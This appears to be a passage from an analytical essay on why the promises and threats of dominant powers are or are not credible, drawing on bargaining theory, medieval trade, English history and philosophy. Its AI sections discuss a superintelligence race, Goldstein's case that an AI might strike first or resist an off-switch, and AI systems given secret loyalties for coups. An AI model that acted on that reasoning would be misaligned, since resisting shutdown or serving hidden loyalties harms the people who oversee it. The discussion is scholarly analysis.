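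Sechser's other objection matters more for the question of dominance. If force cost the United States so little, its opponents would have no reason to doubt that it would use force. Chamberlain anticipates this, arguing that they doubt its staying power and expect a few bombs followed by a withdrawal. Sechser answers that if force cost so little, the United States would have no reason to withdraw. He thinks that force is "not cheap enough", because a long ground war remains very costly. When the United States threatened Libya in 2011, President Obama announced that he would not send ground troops, so Muammar Gaddafi knew the limits of American resolve.

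Sechser's own data give some support to the idea that signals matter. Threats succeeded half the time when they came with a show of military force and one time in eight when they did not. But on his account, weak states can hold out against the United States because conquering and occupying them is still expensive. That expense depends on how wars are fought today, and a party that could occupy a country as cheaply as it now bombs one would not face this constraint.

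### Threatening before one side pulls ahead

If threats stop working once one side is far stronger, the weaker side has to make them before then. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue that a state with sole control of a superintelligence could dominate all the others, so its rivals would sabotage any project that seemed close to building one. The methods range from spying and covert cyberattacks to missile strikes on data centres. They call the resulting standoff *Mutual Assured AI Malfunction* (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction, and think it already describes the position of the leading AI powers.

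Threatening to sabotage a rival's project has a major advantage over threatening to punish a theft. In the two-move game, the weak side can punish only by hurting itself over something it has already lost. A state that resorts to sabotage still has its independence to protect, so it may prefer the risks of sabotage to the prospect of being dominated. Sabotage also denies the rival what it hoped to gain, much as scorched earth would.

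It is much less certain that a state would notice in time. Nobody can miss a nuclear attack, but a decisive advance in AI might come from a better algorithm running on computers a rival already knows about. Defenders of MAIM answer that the largest projects need huge data centres, a lot of electricity and thousands of employees, all of which spies can watch. They add that deterrence has never required certainty. In the earlier arithmetic, a 27% chance of punishment is enough to make a strong side hold back if punishment would leave it with −3.

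Schelling's point about Berlin raises a further difficulty, since the western sectors had a border and no one has drawn an equally clear line between ordinary AI progress and a bid for dominance. A state can approach superintelligence in steps that are each too small to justify bombing a data centre. One possible line is the point at which AI systems take over AI research and improve themselves with little human help. But companies hand over that work gradually, and a rival would struggle to tell from outside how far they had gone.

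Sabotage could also start the war it is meant to prevent, particularly if the data centre is in a nuclear-armed state. A state that fears an attack can bury its computers, spread them over many sites or hide them, and it can rebuild after an attack. Supporters reply that cyberattacks would come long before missiles, and that a delay is valuable if governments use it to negotiate. They also argue that an unrestrained race carries a larger risk of war. Whether it does depends on how much governments would fear a rival's superintelligence, and no past crisis shows how they would act.

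Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) would bind governments, and would restrain a superintelligence only by delaying its construction. The threat would also work only until a state got far enough ahead to protect its data centres or retaliate ruinously against a saboteur. A government that expects to reach that point soon has a reason to hurry, and its rivals have a reason to strike before it does.

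## Why are the promises of the strong hard to believe?

A government that is about to pull far ahead of its rivals could try to prevent sabotage by promising to leave them alone afterwards. Even if the promise were sincere, the rivals would have to rely on it when they could no longer punish the government for breaking it. Power makes a party's promises harder to believe, even though it makes its threats more credible, so it can keep the strong side from reaching agreements that it wants.

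### Giving in has to be safe

Schelling pointed out that "one more step and I shoot" works only if the person threatened believes he won't be shot if he stops. A promise of restraint in return for compliance is called an *assurance*. Schelling thought assurances were harder to give when demanding that someone act than when demanding only that he refrain, because someone told to move back a mile has to wonder whether he will then be told to move back another.

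Iraq's leaders had this worry after the 1991 Gulf War. The senior minister Tariq Aziz told UN weapons inspectors that however far Iraq complied, "we do not have any guarantee that you will not attack us again". Before the 2003 invasion, the United States would not promise that Saddam Hussein could stay in power if he gave up his weapons, so he had little to gain by complying. Muammar Gaddafi got assurances that the United States would not press for regime change, and in 2003 he agreed to dismantle Libya's nuclear programme, but the United States intervened against him eight years later.

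*Coercion and the Credibility of Assurances* (Cebul, Dafoe and Monteiro, 2021) uses such cases to explain why the world's most powerful state so often fails to get its way. A stronger state is more willing to go to war, which makes its present threat more believable, but it is also more likely to make another demand later, as in Sechser's account. Power can therefore make a target either more or less willing to yield. *Damned If They Do, Damned If They Don't* (Pauly, 2024) calls this the *assurance dilemma* and illustrates it with the bargaining over Iran's nuclear programme.

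In Sechser's account, weak states refuse demands to look tough, but Cebul and colleagues think a simpler motive is enough to explain refusal. A target that expects more demands whether or not it complies gains nothing by complying, so it may as well keep what it has for as long as it can.

They tested part of this theory in March 2018 on a nationally representative sample of 1,028 Americans, who answered as if they were policy advisers. In an imaginary crisis set in 2025, China demands that the United States recognise its sovereignty over the Diaoyu Islands, which Japan administers and calls the Senkakus. China's leader says he looks forward to peaceful relations, but threatens "active measures" if the United States refuses. Experts in the story take this to mean provocations against American forces in the East China Sea.

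The researchers randomly varied two details. Some respondents read that the United States had military superiority in the region, and others that China did. Some read that China had kept a 2020 agreement with Vietnam to divide the Paracel Islands, and others that it had since pressed Vietnam for more. Respondents then rated, on five-point scales, how likely China was to move against American forces if the United States refused the demand, and how likely if it gave in. They also chose one of four responses, from accepting the demand to rejecting it at all costs. The average effects, in points on these scales, were as follows:

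| | China is the stronger side | China kept its deal with Vietnam |
|---|---|---|
| Belief in China's threat | +0.40 | no detectable effect |
| Belief in China's assurance | −0.18 | +0.34 |
| Willingness to resist | −0.18 | −0.29 |

Chinese superiority made respondents trust the assurance less, but it strengthened their belief in the threat by about twice as much, so on balance they became more willing to give in. Cebul and colleagues point out that the typical respondent thought China only as likely as not to carry out its threat, so more power could still make the threat much more believable. If a target already believes the threat, more power may do little except weaken trust in the assurance. The experiment did not test that case, which is the closest to real dominance.

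The effects were also small. Which side had military superiority explained less than 1% of the variation in how much people trusted the assurance. The respondents were citizens of a superpower, and people in a small country facing China might worry more about further demands.

A record of restraint did more for the strong side. It made respondents about 13% less willing to resist without weakening the threat, and the researchers found no sign that it worked less well when China was the stronger side. They suggest that such a record might help by showing that a state's aims are limited and by giving the state something to lose, since a state that breaks its word will find it harder to get its way next time.

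The first reason is weaker when a state's power is growing, because its record shows only how it behaved with the power it had at the time. That record may also reflect a leader more than a country. Otto von Bismarck took no Austrian territory after defeating Austria, and his careful diplomacy helped delay an alliance between France and Russia for decades, but his successors squandered the advantage. The second reason holds only while the state still needs others to trust it.

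### When power is about to shift

War destroys things that the two sides could have shared, so there should always be some deal that both prefer to fighting. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, the political scientist James Fearon (1995) asked why they sometimes fight anyway. One of his answers is a *commitment problem*, in which both sides want the deal but one will later have reason to break it and cannot prove that it won't.

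Suppose two sides have 100 to share in each of four periods. A war would destroy a fifth of this, and the winner would take the remaining 80 in each period from then on. One side is rising, so the other's chance of winning a war falls from 50% in the first period to 10% in every later one.

If the declining side fights now, it has an even chance of getting 80 in each of four periods, which is worth 160 in total. If it waits, a war will be worth only 8 a period to it, so the rising side will have no reason to leave it more than that. The most the rising side can offer for peace is the whole 100 in the first period. The declining side would then get 100 + 3 × 8 = 124, which is less than 160, so it attacks.

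| | Declining side gets | Rising side gets |
|---|---|---|
| War now | 160 | 160 |
| Peace, if the rising side sets the terms later | 124 at most | 276 or more |
| A promise of 45 a period, if kept | 180 | 220 |

Both sides would do better than in a war if the rising side kept its promise of 45 a period. The declining side rejects the promise because nothing would make the rising side keep it after the first period. The rising side loses 60 because it can't bind itself, three times what the declining side loses.

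Neither side has misjudged the odds or the other's motives. Fearon stresses that the declining side attacks because of the peace it would have to accept later, not because it expects to be attacked. In his example, German leaders in 1914 feared that a stronger Russia could push harder in the Balkans and endanger Austria-Hungary. Russia might have gained by promising restraint, but nobody could have held it to that promise once it was stronger.

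The rising side may therefore gain by staying weaker than it could be. If it gave up enough of its new strength to leave the other side a 25% chance of winning later, the other side could count on 20 a period. Together with the full 100 at the start, that would give the other side 160, as much as it would get from war, and the rising side would keep 240. Fearon sees something like this in the old European practice of "compensation", in which states that gained territory let their rivals gain some too. The declining side could also help by binding itself to fight later if offered less than 20 a period. The rising side would then rather concede 20 and keep 80 than fight for an average of 72.

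### What the result assumes

In the example, the rising side sets the terms. Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, lets the declining side make the offers instead. The declining side then needs to give the rising side only the 72 a period it would get from a war, and keeps 28 for itself. Waiting is worth 100 + 3 × 28 = 184 to the declining side, and there is no war. But with seven or more periods, the declining side does better by fighting at once, even if it makes all the offers.

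The shift also has to be sudden to cause a war. Suppose the declining side's chance of winning falls from 50% to 40%, then 30%, and reaches 10% only in the last period. The rising side can keep the peace by leaving it 64, 48, 40 and 8 in the four periods. In each period, the declining side's remaining shares add up to exactly what a war would be worth to it, so it never gains by starting one. It ends up as weak as it would after a sudden shift, and it gets only the 160 that fighting at the start would have been worth, but neither side destroys anything.

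Under Powell's general condition, war follows when power shifts in a single period by more than the two sides would save by not fighting. If war destroys a fifth of what they share, and both are patient and have a long future ahead, the threshold is a fall of more than 25 percentage points in one side's chance of winning. He shows that an advantage in striking first has the same effect, because a side that waits gives the other the chance to strike. In the same example, if attacking first instead of second raises a side's chance of winning by more than 25 points, every peaceful division leaves at least one side better off attacking.

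A third assumption is that the winner keeps everything for good. A war that only interrupted the other side's rise would be worth less than 160 to the declining side. The example also assumes that neither side cares about the other. If the rising side would leave the declining side 20 a period out of goodwill, that would be enough to keep the peace, but only if the declining side could tell that the goodwill was real and would last.

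The historical record supports the theory only in part. Fearon himself thinks fear of Russia made Germany more willing to risk war in 1914 but did not cause the war alone. In 1953, President Dwight Eisenhower, worried about the cost of deterring the Soviet Union indefinitely, wrote to his secretary of state about whether the United States might have to start a war before the Soviets had a large nuclear force. The United States did not attack. The theory also implies that a rising state should avoid war, since it will be stronger later. Monteiro and Debs (2018), in *An Economic Theory of War*, name Germany and Japan in the Second World War as rising states that fought anyway.

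Sometimes the thing in dispute is itself a source of power, like the islands that Stalin demanded from Finland. Fearon says the Finns refused in large part because they did not trust Stalin not to use his new position to press for more, as he had just done in the Baltic states.

### Humans and a rising AI

In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* (2025), the philosopher Simon Goldstein applies this theory to humans and AI systems of roughly human power whose goals conflict with ours. He argues that several things that usually keep the peace between states would be missing.

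In Goldstein's account, humanity is the declining side. AI systems improve steadily as developers use more data and computing power, and states can often adjust to steady change. But AI systems sometimes gain an ability abruptly, and systems that help to improve their successors could speed up progress further. Goldstein thinks such jumps are especially dangerous because they leave little time to negotiate a new bargain or find allies. Humans who expect much worse terms later have a reason to act early. In Mohseni's model, they may halt an AI project that both sides would gain from continuing. An AI that foresaw this would have a reason to attack first.

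Some of the likely disputes would be about power itself, like the one over the Finnish islands. Humans might demand an off-switch, which would weaken the AI, or an AI might ask to be allowed to improve itself, which would shift power away from humans. Goldstein sees no obvious compromise on self-improvement, because even a little of it would shift some power to the AI.

Poor measurement is a separate cause of war, because the two sides may disagree about who would win. Suppose they are fighting over 100 and a war would destroy a fifth of it. If each side thinks it has a 70% chance of winning, each expects 56 from war, and no division of 100 can give both of them that much. Goldstein thinks such disagreements are likely because nobody knows how to turn a score on a test of AI abilities into a chance of victory. There has never been a war between humans and AIs to learn from, and one might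 be fought over computer networks instead of land. Humans might also be overconfident because they have always thought of AI systems as obedient tools.

Better measurement would help with this disagreement but not with the commitment problem, which arises in the four-period example even though both sides know the odds exactly. It could even lead to an earlier war, if humans learned from it how far behind they were about to fall.

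Goldstein's last concern is how far a war would escalate. Enemies often limit a war without a formal agreement by settling on a *focal point*, a line that each expects the other to notice and respect, such as a river or the distinction between nuclear and conventional weapons. In his example, each side gets 0.4 if both hold back and 0.1 if both fight without limits. If only one holds back, it gets nothing and the other gets 0.3. Holding back makes sense only for a side that thinks the other is at least 50% likely to do the same.

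Focal points for limiting a war usually depend on the two sides having similar things to lose. Each spares the other's cities partly to protect its own. An AI may have no cities, civilians or territory, so humans would have nothing comparable to spare in return, and its data centres may stand inside human cities. Without such limits a war would be worse, but that prospect can make both sides keener to avoid one. In the four-period example, if war destroyed half of what the two sides shared, fighting now would be worth only 100 to the declining side, while waiting could be worth up to 115, so the peace could hold.

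Goldstein suggests remedies for each of these problems. Humans could limit how fast AI systems improve and stop them from improving one another. In the example, this would slow the fall in the declining side's chances or keep them from dropping below 25%. Humans could also develop tests of the abilities that matter in a conflict, run war games, and study how AI systems reach their decisions. They could create focal points by separating civilian from military AI systems, or by giving AI systems their own territory, perhaps in Antarctica. He also suggests making peace more valuable to AI systems by letting them own property, make contracts and take part in democratic politics.

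Some of these measures conflict with each other. A territory would give AI systems something to lose, but they could also use it to grow stronger. A limit on AI progress would bind only the developers and governments that kept to it, and each would have reason to doubt that the others would.

The remedies would also have to come early. Goldstein leaves out AI systems that are vastly stronger than humans, comparing a conflict with them to people stepping on an ant-hill. In the four-period example, the rising side needs the declining side's trust only in the first period, because after that the declining side will accept 8 whether or not it trusts the rising side.

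## What has held rulers to their word, and would AI remove it?

No court could make a king repay money he borrowed from his subjects, so he was in much the same position as a rising power that promises restraint. Many kings broke their promises, but some rulers and cities kept theirs for generations, even though no single subject or merchant could have punished them for cheating. Economists and historians have tried to explain why.

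### The bandit who settles down

In the 1920s, the warlord Feng Yu-hsiang heavily taxed the part of China he controlled and used his army to suppress bandits. Most people there apparently much preferred him to the bandits, although he was in effect a thief who never left. In *Dictatorship, Democracy, and Development*, the economist Mancur Olson (1993) argues that their preference made sense. He contrasts a *roving bandit*, who takes what he can and moves on, with a *stationary bandit*, who holds a territory and keeps other thieves out. People who expect a roving bandit produce little. A stationary bandit gets more by taking only part of what people produce, because they then produce more for him to tax. Thompson applies the same distinction to AI.

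Suppose the tax rate that brings in the most revenue is one third, as in one of Olson's examples. The ruler then gets a third of any rise in national income. A road that adds $4 to national income for every dollar spent brings him $1.33, so he builds it. A road that adds $2 brings him only 67 cents, so he doesn't build it, although the country would gain. Olson compares this ruler to a rancher who protects and waters his cattle. The comparison also holds in a less comforting way, since a rancher looks after a herd only while it is worth more to him than its feed.

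The ruler's restraint also depends on how long he expects to rule. A mill worth 100 that pays 10 a year in tax is safe only from a ruler who expects to collect that tax for more than ten years. Olson thought this was one reason subjects could sincerely wish their king a long life, and one reason hereditary succession was useful even though a king's son is almost never the most able candidate. A promise to leave the mill alone doesn't help much, because an absolute ruler can by definition overrule any judge. Olson knew of no long, unbroken line of absolute rulers who always respected their subjects' property and contracts.

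In *Are stationary bandits better?* (Marginal Revolution, 2006), the economist Tyler Cowen objects that Olson treats a dictator as something like a profit-maximizer, and cites Stalin and Mao as counterexamples. Olson allowed that autocrats spend heavily on armies, prestige and conquest. But by his argument, a ruler has reason to hold back only as far as he wants what a prosperous population can give him.

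### Why one merchant's boycott was not enough

Unlike most subjects, foreign merchants in medieval Europe could defend themselves against a ruler by taking their business elsewhere. In 1994 Avner Greif, Paul Milgrom and Barry Weingast asked why this defence was not enough by itself. Greif sets out their model again in *Securing Property Rights from the Grabbing Hand of the State*, a chapter of a 2006 book.

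In the model, a city taxes trade and pays to protect the merchants who bring it. It can save money by leaving some of them unprotected, which in practice could mean letting a mob rob them or robbing them itself. A cheated merchant never comes back. Each new merchant adds less to the city's trade than the one before, until another adds nothing.

Suppose that *n* merchants together do trade worth 10*n*(200 − *n*) a year, which reaches its peak of 100,000 when there are 100 of them. The city collects 15% of this in tax, spends 10% on protection and keeps 5%. Its discount factor is 0.75, so losing 1 in every later year is as bad as losing 3 now. The city's gain from cheating one merchant, and its later losses, are then as follows (rounded):

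| Merchants trading | Gain from cheating one | Loss if only he stays away | Loss if they all stay away |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 190 | 272 | 2,850 |
| 50 | 150 | 152 | 11,250 |
| 75 | 125 | 77 | 14,063 |
| 100 | 100 | 2 | 15,000 |

With 10 merchants, each is valuable enough for the city to protect him. With 100, the city loses little if one leaves, because the others take over nearly all his business. If four friends leave with him, the city still loses only 38. A merchant's own boycott stops protecting him once there are more than 50 merchants.

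A boycott by all the merchants would deter the city at any of these levels, and the city would benefit from facing that threat. Without it, a sensible 51st merchant stays at home, so trade stops growing at 75,000 a year and the city keeps 3,750. The threat allows trade to reach 100,000, and the city then keeps 5,000. This would explain why powerful rulers gave foreign merchants the right to organize, hold their own courts and elect consuls.

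A joint boycott is hard to keep up, however. When most merchants stay away, the few who still come are valuable again, so the city has reason to treat them well and they have reason to trade. In the example, the city could cheat half of its 100 merchants and go on trading honestly with the other half, gaining 5,000 and losing 3,750. To prevent this, the merchants who have not been cheated have to stay away too. Greif and his co-authors argue that *merchant guilds*, associations that controlled trade in their members' home towns, could make them do so, because a member who ignored a boycott could lose his privileges at home.

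### Bruges and its foreign merchants

The best evidence for the model comes from Bruges, which repeatedly broke its promises to German merchants. In 1280 the Germans moved their trade to nearby Aardenburg, along with most of the other foreign merchants. Bruges offered new terms two years later and the Germans returned, but the city kept its word only to well-organized groups, such as the Italians and the Spaniards. The German association in Bruges, the Kontor, had no power over merchants outside the city, so it could not threaten a boycott by itself.

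The German towns then learned to discipline one another. When Bremen refused to join an embargo against Norway in 1284, the others expelled its merchants from every Kontor. From 1307 to 1309 the Germans boycotted Bruges on their own, and this time the city kept the agreement that followed. Trade in Flanders grew for the next fifty years. In 1358 the Hansa, the league of German trading towns, imposed another embargo and threatened to permanently exclude any town that broke it. Bruges tried to win over Cologne with special privileges, but Cologne refused, and Bruges came to terms in 1360.

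Other rulers lost trade because merchants could not trust them. In 1340 the ruler of Tabriz, in Persia, confiscated the goods of many Genoese traders, and Genoa banned trade with the city. Four years later he promised compensation and good treatment. The traders returned, and many were robbed and killed. A later ruler invited the Italians back, but he could not offer the guarantees they wanted, so they stayed away, though both sides had valued the trade.

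### Protection or monopoly?

In *Social Capital and Collusion* (2003), Roberta Dessí and Sheilagh Ogilvie think the model gives guilds too much credit. They point out that most guilds were groups of local traders with privileges from their own rulers, so they cannot have arisen to restrain foreign rulers. Guilds also caused some of the violence that merchants feared, by fighting one another over privileges. And their boycotts were incomplete. When Pisa's merchants boycotted Sicily in 1137, the Genoese and Venetians went on trading there. During the 1358 embargo on Bruges, merchants from some Hansa towns smuggled goods in.

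On this account, guilds were useful to a ruler mainly because they helped him tax trade. A ruler could not see how good a year's trade had been, so a tax collector could report a bad year and keep the difference. The collector was usually too poor to pay the ruler in advance for the right to collect the tax. A guild could pay in advance by pooling its members' money, and in return the ruler gave it a local monopoly. Consumers and excluded traders bore the burden.

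Unlike the earlier model, this explains why guilds so often paid rulers for monopolies. It is a weaker objection to the idea that boycotts could restrain a ruler, since Dessí and Ogilvie accept that a partial embargo by a large enough group would have had some effect. Both accounts could also be true of the same guild, because a monopoly at home gave its members something to lose if they broke a boycott abroad.

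Harbord and von der Fehr (2011), in *Coordination, Compensation and the Expansion of Trade*, model a boycott that merchants don't have to be forced to join. They noticed that merchants usually demanded compensation and stayed away only until they got it. In the example, a city that has cheated one of its 100 merchants owes him 133 the following year, which at its discount factor cancels the 100 it gained. Paying him restores the city's income of 5,000 a year, while merchants who break the boycott can safely bring it at most 3,750. The city therefore prefers to cheat the boycott-breakers and then settle with the guild, and merchants who foresee this stay away voluntarily.

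For this to work, a guild has to limit its membership, which brings back some of the monopoly that Dessí and Ogilvie describe. Harbord and von der Fehr also show that the case for guilds depends on what the city saves by cheating. In the table, the city saves the full 10% on the cheated merchant's trade. If it saved only the cost of protecting the trade that would vanish without him, a boycott by him alone would deter it as effectively as a boycott by all the merchants.

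### A king who needed money

English kings in the early seventeenth century treated their lenders much as Tabriz treated the Genoese. In 1617 James I borrowed almost £100,000 in London for one year at 10%. When the year ended, he paid the interest but kept the principal, and made the lenders agree to renew the loan. They weren't repaid until 1628. *Constitutions and Commitment* (North and Weingast, 1989) explains why the prospect of borrowing again didn't make kings more honest. Wars were frequent and increasingly expensive, and a king who might lose his throne had little reason to care about his credit ten years later. In the earlier formula, war lowered his discount factor.

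Parliament deposed James II in the Glorious Revolution of 1688 and gave the crown to William and Mary on new terms. Monarchs now needed Parliament's consent to raise new taxes or change the terms of a loan, and they could no longer dismiss judges at will. North and Weingast call this arrangement *self-enforcing*, meaning each side kept the agreement because doing so was in its interest. By then the king's opponents had dethroned two kings, so the threat to remove a third was credible. Parliament also gave William enough revenue to fight a major war against France.

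Government debt grew from about £1 million in 1688 to nearly £17 million in 1697, and the interest rate on new long-term loans fell from 14% in the early 1690s to 3% in the 1730s. North and Weingast take both changes as evidence that lenders now trusted the government. Sussman and Yafeh, in a later paper also called *Constitutions and Commitment*, found instead that the risk premium on British debt stayed high and even rose in the decades after 1688, so the revolution's effect on interest rates is doubtful. The growth in lending is easier to establish, although the war also gave the government far more reason to borrow. Other critics say the important reforms came gradually, before the revolution. Cox (2012), in *Was the Glorious Revolution a Constitutional Watershed?*, still considers the revolution a turning point, but because of a different set of reforms.

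North and Weingast stress that the English crown, unlike the French and Spanish crowns, had no standing army to crush the first uprising against it. They think that with such an army the king might well have won, and England might have developed more like France and Spain.

### Subjects who have to act together

Removing a king requires enough people to act at the same time. Weingast (1997), in *The Political Foundations of Democracy and the Rule of the Law*, treats this as the central problem of limiting governments. In his model, a sovereign faces two groups of citizens and can stay in power with the support of either, so he can rob one and share the proceeds with the other.

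Suppose two groups each have 10, and the sovereign takes 4 from the first and gives 1 of it to the second. Each group that resists loses 1, and resistance works only if both take part. If the first group resists alone, it ends with 5 instead of 6. The second group gets 11 by staying out and 9 by helping, so it has a reason to help only if it expects to be robbed next and will then need the first group's support. The groups must also agree on which acts call for resistance. A constitution can help by setting out in advance what the sovereign may not do, so that each group can expect the other to react to the same violations.

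James II's reign followed this pattern closely. In the 1680s the crown issued new charters to English boroughs to shut out its opponents, the Whigs. Of the 104 members of Parliament those boroughs then elected, only one was a Whig. The king's own supporters accepted this, but between 1686 and 1688 he turned on them as well, and they joined the opposition to remove him.

### Reform under threat of revolt

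A ruling elite that fears a revolt can try to buy off the poor, but the poor have reason to doubt that the payments will last. *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?* (Acemoglu and Robinson, 2000) uses this problem to explain why nineteenth-century elites gave the vote to people who would use it to tax them. Suppose a revolution would bring the poor 30 a year for good, but they can organize one only in one year out of four. The elite has no reason to pay in the other three years, so even if it handed over 100 in every dangerous year, the poor would average only 25 a year. The vote lets them set taxes in the quiet years too, so it can be worth more to them than a revolution.

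Acemoglu and Robinson note that large increases in redistribution have often followed major moves towards democracy. The timing of some reforms also fits their account. Denmark, Luxembourg, Belgium and the Netherlands introduced democratic reforms after the revolutions of 1848 in France and parts of Germany, according to Democratic Audit's *The threat of revolution can play a pivotal role in spurring democratisation*. Inefficient institutions often persist because of the same difficulty with promises, according to the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences (2024) in its account of the work for which Acemoglu and Robinson shared that year's economics prize.

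Olson was more sceptical of popular revolt. A person who joins an uprising bears the full risk but gets only a tiny share of the benefit, so determined autocrats have survived while inflicting terrible suffering. He thought democracy emerged on its own only where several leaders were too evenly matched for any one to become the next dictator, as in England after its civil wars. Both accounts depend on people who can organize well enough to fight.

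### What the rulers needed

These rulers all needed something that other people could withhold. Olson's bandit needed people to work, Bruges needed merchants, and William III needed taxes and loans. Rulers also need people to fight for them. Myerson (2008), in *The Autocrat's Credibility Problem and Foundations of the Constitutional State*, argues that supporters will do so only if they trust the ruler to reward them after he wins, so the ruler gains by having a court or council that can hold him to his promises. Dragu and Polborn make a similar point about officials, who can use a widely known law to judge which orders their colleagues are likely to regard as illegitimate and might also refuse.

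When a ruler found a substitute for the people he depended on, the restraint could disappear. North and Weingast report that medieval states mostly honoured their debts, but a series of major defaults came when a second, usually more plentiful source of money appeared. Edward I of England confiscated the wealth of the Jews in the late thirteenth century, once Italian merchants had begun operating on a larger scale. Philip IV of France did the same to the Templars, a military order, in similar circumstances.

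### Power without subjects

Sufficiently capable AI could give rulers another source of almost everything they have needed from people, including labour, tax revenue, administration and soldiers. Three works published in 2025 examine what might follow.

In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Jan Kulveit and colleagues argue that people could lose control of their societies without any AI seizing power. Economies, cultures and states serve human interests partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because these systems need people to run them. A state that taxes workers has to keep them productive, and one that relies on human police and soldiers has to keep their loyalty. As AI takes over this work, the pressure to serve people weakens. These changes can reinforce each other, because companies that need few workers can still spend money to influence laws and public opinion. Kulveit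 and colleagues think people's loss of influence could become irreversible even if nobody intended it.

Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine call a related problem the *intelligence curse*, after the "resource curse" of states that get their income from oil or minerals and neglect their citizens. They argue that governments and companies will invest less in ordinary people once AI supplies their income. By Olson's arithmetic, a ruler who takes a third of national income gets back $2 for every dollar spent on a school that adds $6 to that income. If AI can do most of the graduates' work and the same dollar adds only $1.50, the ruler gets back 50 cents and has no financial reason to keep the school open.

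In *AI-Enabled Coups*, Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that a small group, or even one person, could use AI to replace the many soldiers and officials whose cooperation a coup has always required. They identify three dangers: leaders could build AI systems loyal to themselves instead of to the law, someone could give AI systems secret loyalties that are hard to detect, or a few people could have exclusive access to the most powerful systems. AI would only need to replace the people who might refuse an order, not most workers, so this danger could arrive well before the intelligence curse.

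Norway is an obvious objection to the comparison with oil states. It was an established democracy before it found oil, and it has used the revenue largely for its citizens' benefit. So a state can keep serving its people even when it needs their taxes less. But Norway still needs its citizens as workers, officials and soldiers, and a state with very capable AI might not need people in those roles.

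People might also keep their influence by owning shares in the AI companies or by voting for a share of their profits. Either could make them richer than their wages do now. But property and votes are worth something only if the government respects them. James I's lenders had a legal claim to their money, and it did not protect them. If voters can no longer stop a government by refusing to work or fight for it, they have to rely on other powerful groups or on the government's own respect for the law.

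AI could help citizens as well. A guild had to learn quickly when a ruler cheated someone and then tell every member, and AI could make both much easier. It could help people check government accounts, detect abuses and agree on a response. A government could use the same technology to watch them and break up opposition before it grew, so the effect depends on who has the better systems and who controls the computers that run them.

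The speed and extent of replacement matter too. As in the repeated game at the start, the better a ruler can do without his subjects' cooperation, the more patience he needs to keep his word. So the pressure on him weakens long before AI can replace everyone, but it disappears only when he can do as well without his subjects as with them. A company with powerful AI would still need electricity, chips and legal protection, though it might be other companies and governments, not the public, that could withhold them.

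Davidson and his co-authors propose building the restraint into the AI. Developers and governments could agree that their systems must refuse to help with a coup, let outsiders check them for hidden loyalties, and give several institutions access to the most powerful systems. An AI system that refused an unlawful order would restrain a ruler as Dragu and Polborn's officials do. But officials refuse partly because they have their own consciences and fear punishment, and a ruler cannot easily change thousands of them at once. Anyone who controlled the AI's training could remove its refusals from every copy.

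## Do the strong owe anything to those who cannot resist?

A ruler who no longer needs his subjects may have no selfish reason to keep his word to them, but he may still owe them something. Philosophers disagree about whether someone who robs the helpless commits an injustice or is only being cruel.

In 416 BC Athens sent a fleet to Melos, a small island that had tried to stay out of the war between Athens and Sparta, and demanded that it submit and pay tribute. Thucydides, the Athenian historian of the war, presents the negotiations as a dialogue, much of which he probably composed himself. The Athenian envoys refuse to discuss justice, saying, in Richard Crawley's translation, that right is in question only between equals in power, while "the strong do what they can and the weak suffer what they must". The Melians answer that fair dealing is in Athens' interest too, because Athens may fall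 one day and need mercy. The Athenians say they will take that risk. Melos surrendered after a siege, and the Athenians killed the men and enslaved the women and children.

The Athenian envoys to Melos may have meant only that nobody would hold Athens to account, or also that justice does not apply between unequals at all. The Melians could have accepted the first claim and still said that Athens was about to do them an injustice. Several well-known theories of justice make that accusation hard to support.

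### Hobbes and the need for protection

In *Leviathan* (1651), Thomas Hobbes argues that people are roughly equal because even the weakest can kill the strongest, by a secret plot or by joining with others. Nobody is safe without rules, so everyone gains from a covenant, an agreement to give up the freedom to take whatever one can. Philosophers now use the name *mutual advantage theory* for the view that justice consists of rules that self-interested agents would each gain by accepting.

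Hobbes imagines a "Foole" who thinks it reasonable to break a covenant whenever doing so benefits him. Hobbes answers that a group offering protection would admit someone who openly thinks this way only by mistake, and that nobody should stake his life on other people's mistakes. In *Strategic Justice* (2019), the philosopher Peter Vanderschraaf interprets this answer as an early version of the theorems on repeated games.

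The answer works only for someone who needs protection. Hobbes accepted the implication for those who don't, writing in his discussion of God's right to rule that dominion over everyone belongs naturally to those whose power is irresistible. He also excused people from following his rules of peace when doing so would make them easy prey. A dominant party can't use that excuse, because nobody can prey on it. But Hobbes based the rules on what people must do to survive, and a dominant party will survive without them.

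### Hume's powerless creatures

In *An Enquiry Concerning the Principles of Morals* (1751), David Hume imagined rational creatures living among us who are so weak in body and mind that they could never make us feel their resentment, whatever we did to them. He thought that humanity would require us to treat them gently, but that we "should not, properly speaking, lie under any restraint of justice with regard to them". They would have no property, because they would have to give up anything we wanted.

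This follows from Hume's account of what justice is for. By justice he means the rules that keep possessions secure, let people transfer them by consent and make people keep promises. Zagorac (2015) explains in *Hume's Humanity and the Protection of the Vulnerable* that Hume thinks such rules are useful only when goods are somewhat scarce and people are somewhat selfish and roughly equal in power. Among equals, each person leaves other people's goods alone and in return keeps his own. We gain nothing by leaving the goods of powerless creatures alone, because they couldn't have taken ours anyway.

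Such a rule would be very useful to the creatures, but Hume leaves their interests out because they had no part in making the convention. Baier (1980), in *Hume on Resentment*, objects that children don't make the laws either, but adults can agree on laws that give children rights. She thinks that, on the most charitable reading, Hume means only that the creatures can't rely on their superiors' conventions to protect them.

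Baier also thinks Hume clearly had the relations between men and women in mind. Hume went on to write that Europeans had been tempted to imagine themselves just as superior to Native Americans, and had thrown off all restraints of justice and even of humanity toward them. He also wrote that women in many nations live in something like slavery but can commonly break the men's hold. On Hume's test, then, women have a claim to justice because they can cause trouble when they don't get it.

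In *Hume's theory of justice and Vanderschraaf's Vulnerablity Objection* (2019), the economist Robert Sugden defends Hume against the charge that he leaves the weak with almost nothing. According to Sugden, Hume thought a father's duty to look after his children was as strict as the duty to repay a debt, although only the debt is a matter of justice. The law in Hume's day also required every British parish to support its destitute inhabitants. For Hume, duties of justice and duties of humanity differ in the feelings that produce them, and neither has to be weaker.

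But even a strict duty of humanity would cover less than a duty of justice. Someone who takes the creatures' land and then feeds and houses them well could claim to have treated them gently. Zagorac also doubts that humanity protects them reliably, because people feel sympathy for distant strangers but act mostly for those close to them. The philosopher Brian Barry pointed out that humans could be in the creatures' position if they met a species with far more advanced technology.

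### Gauthier's rule against gains from force

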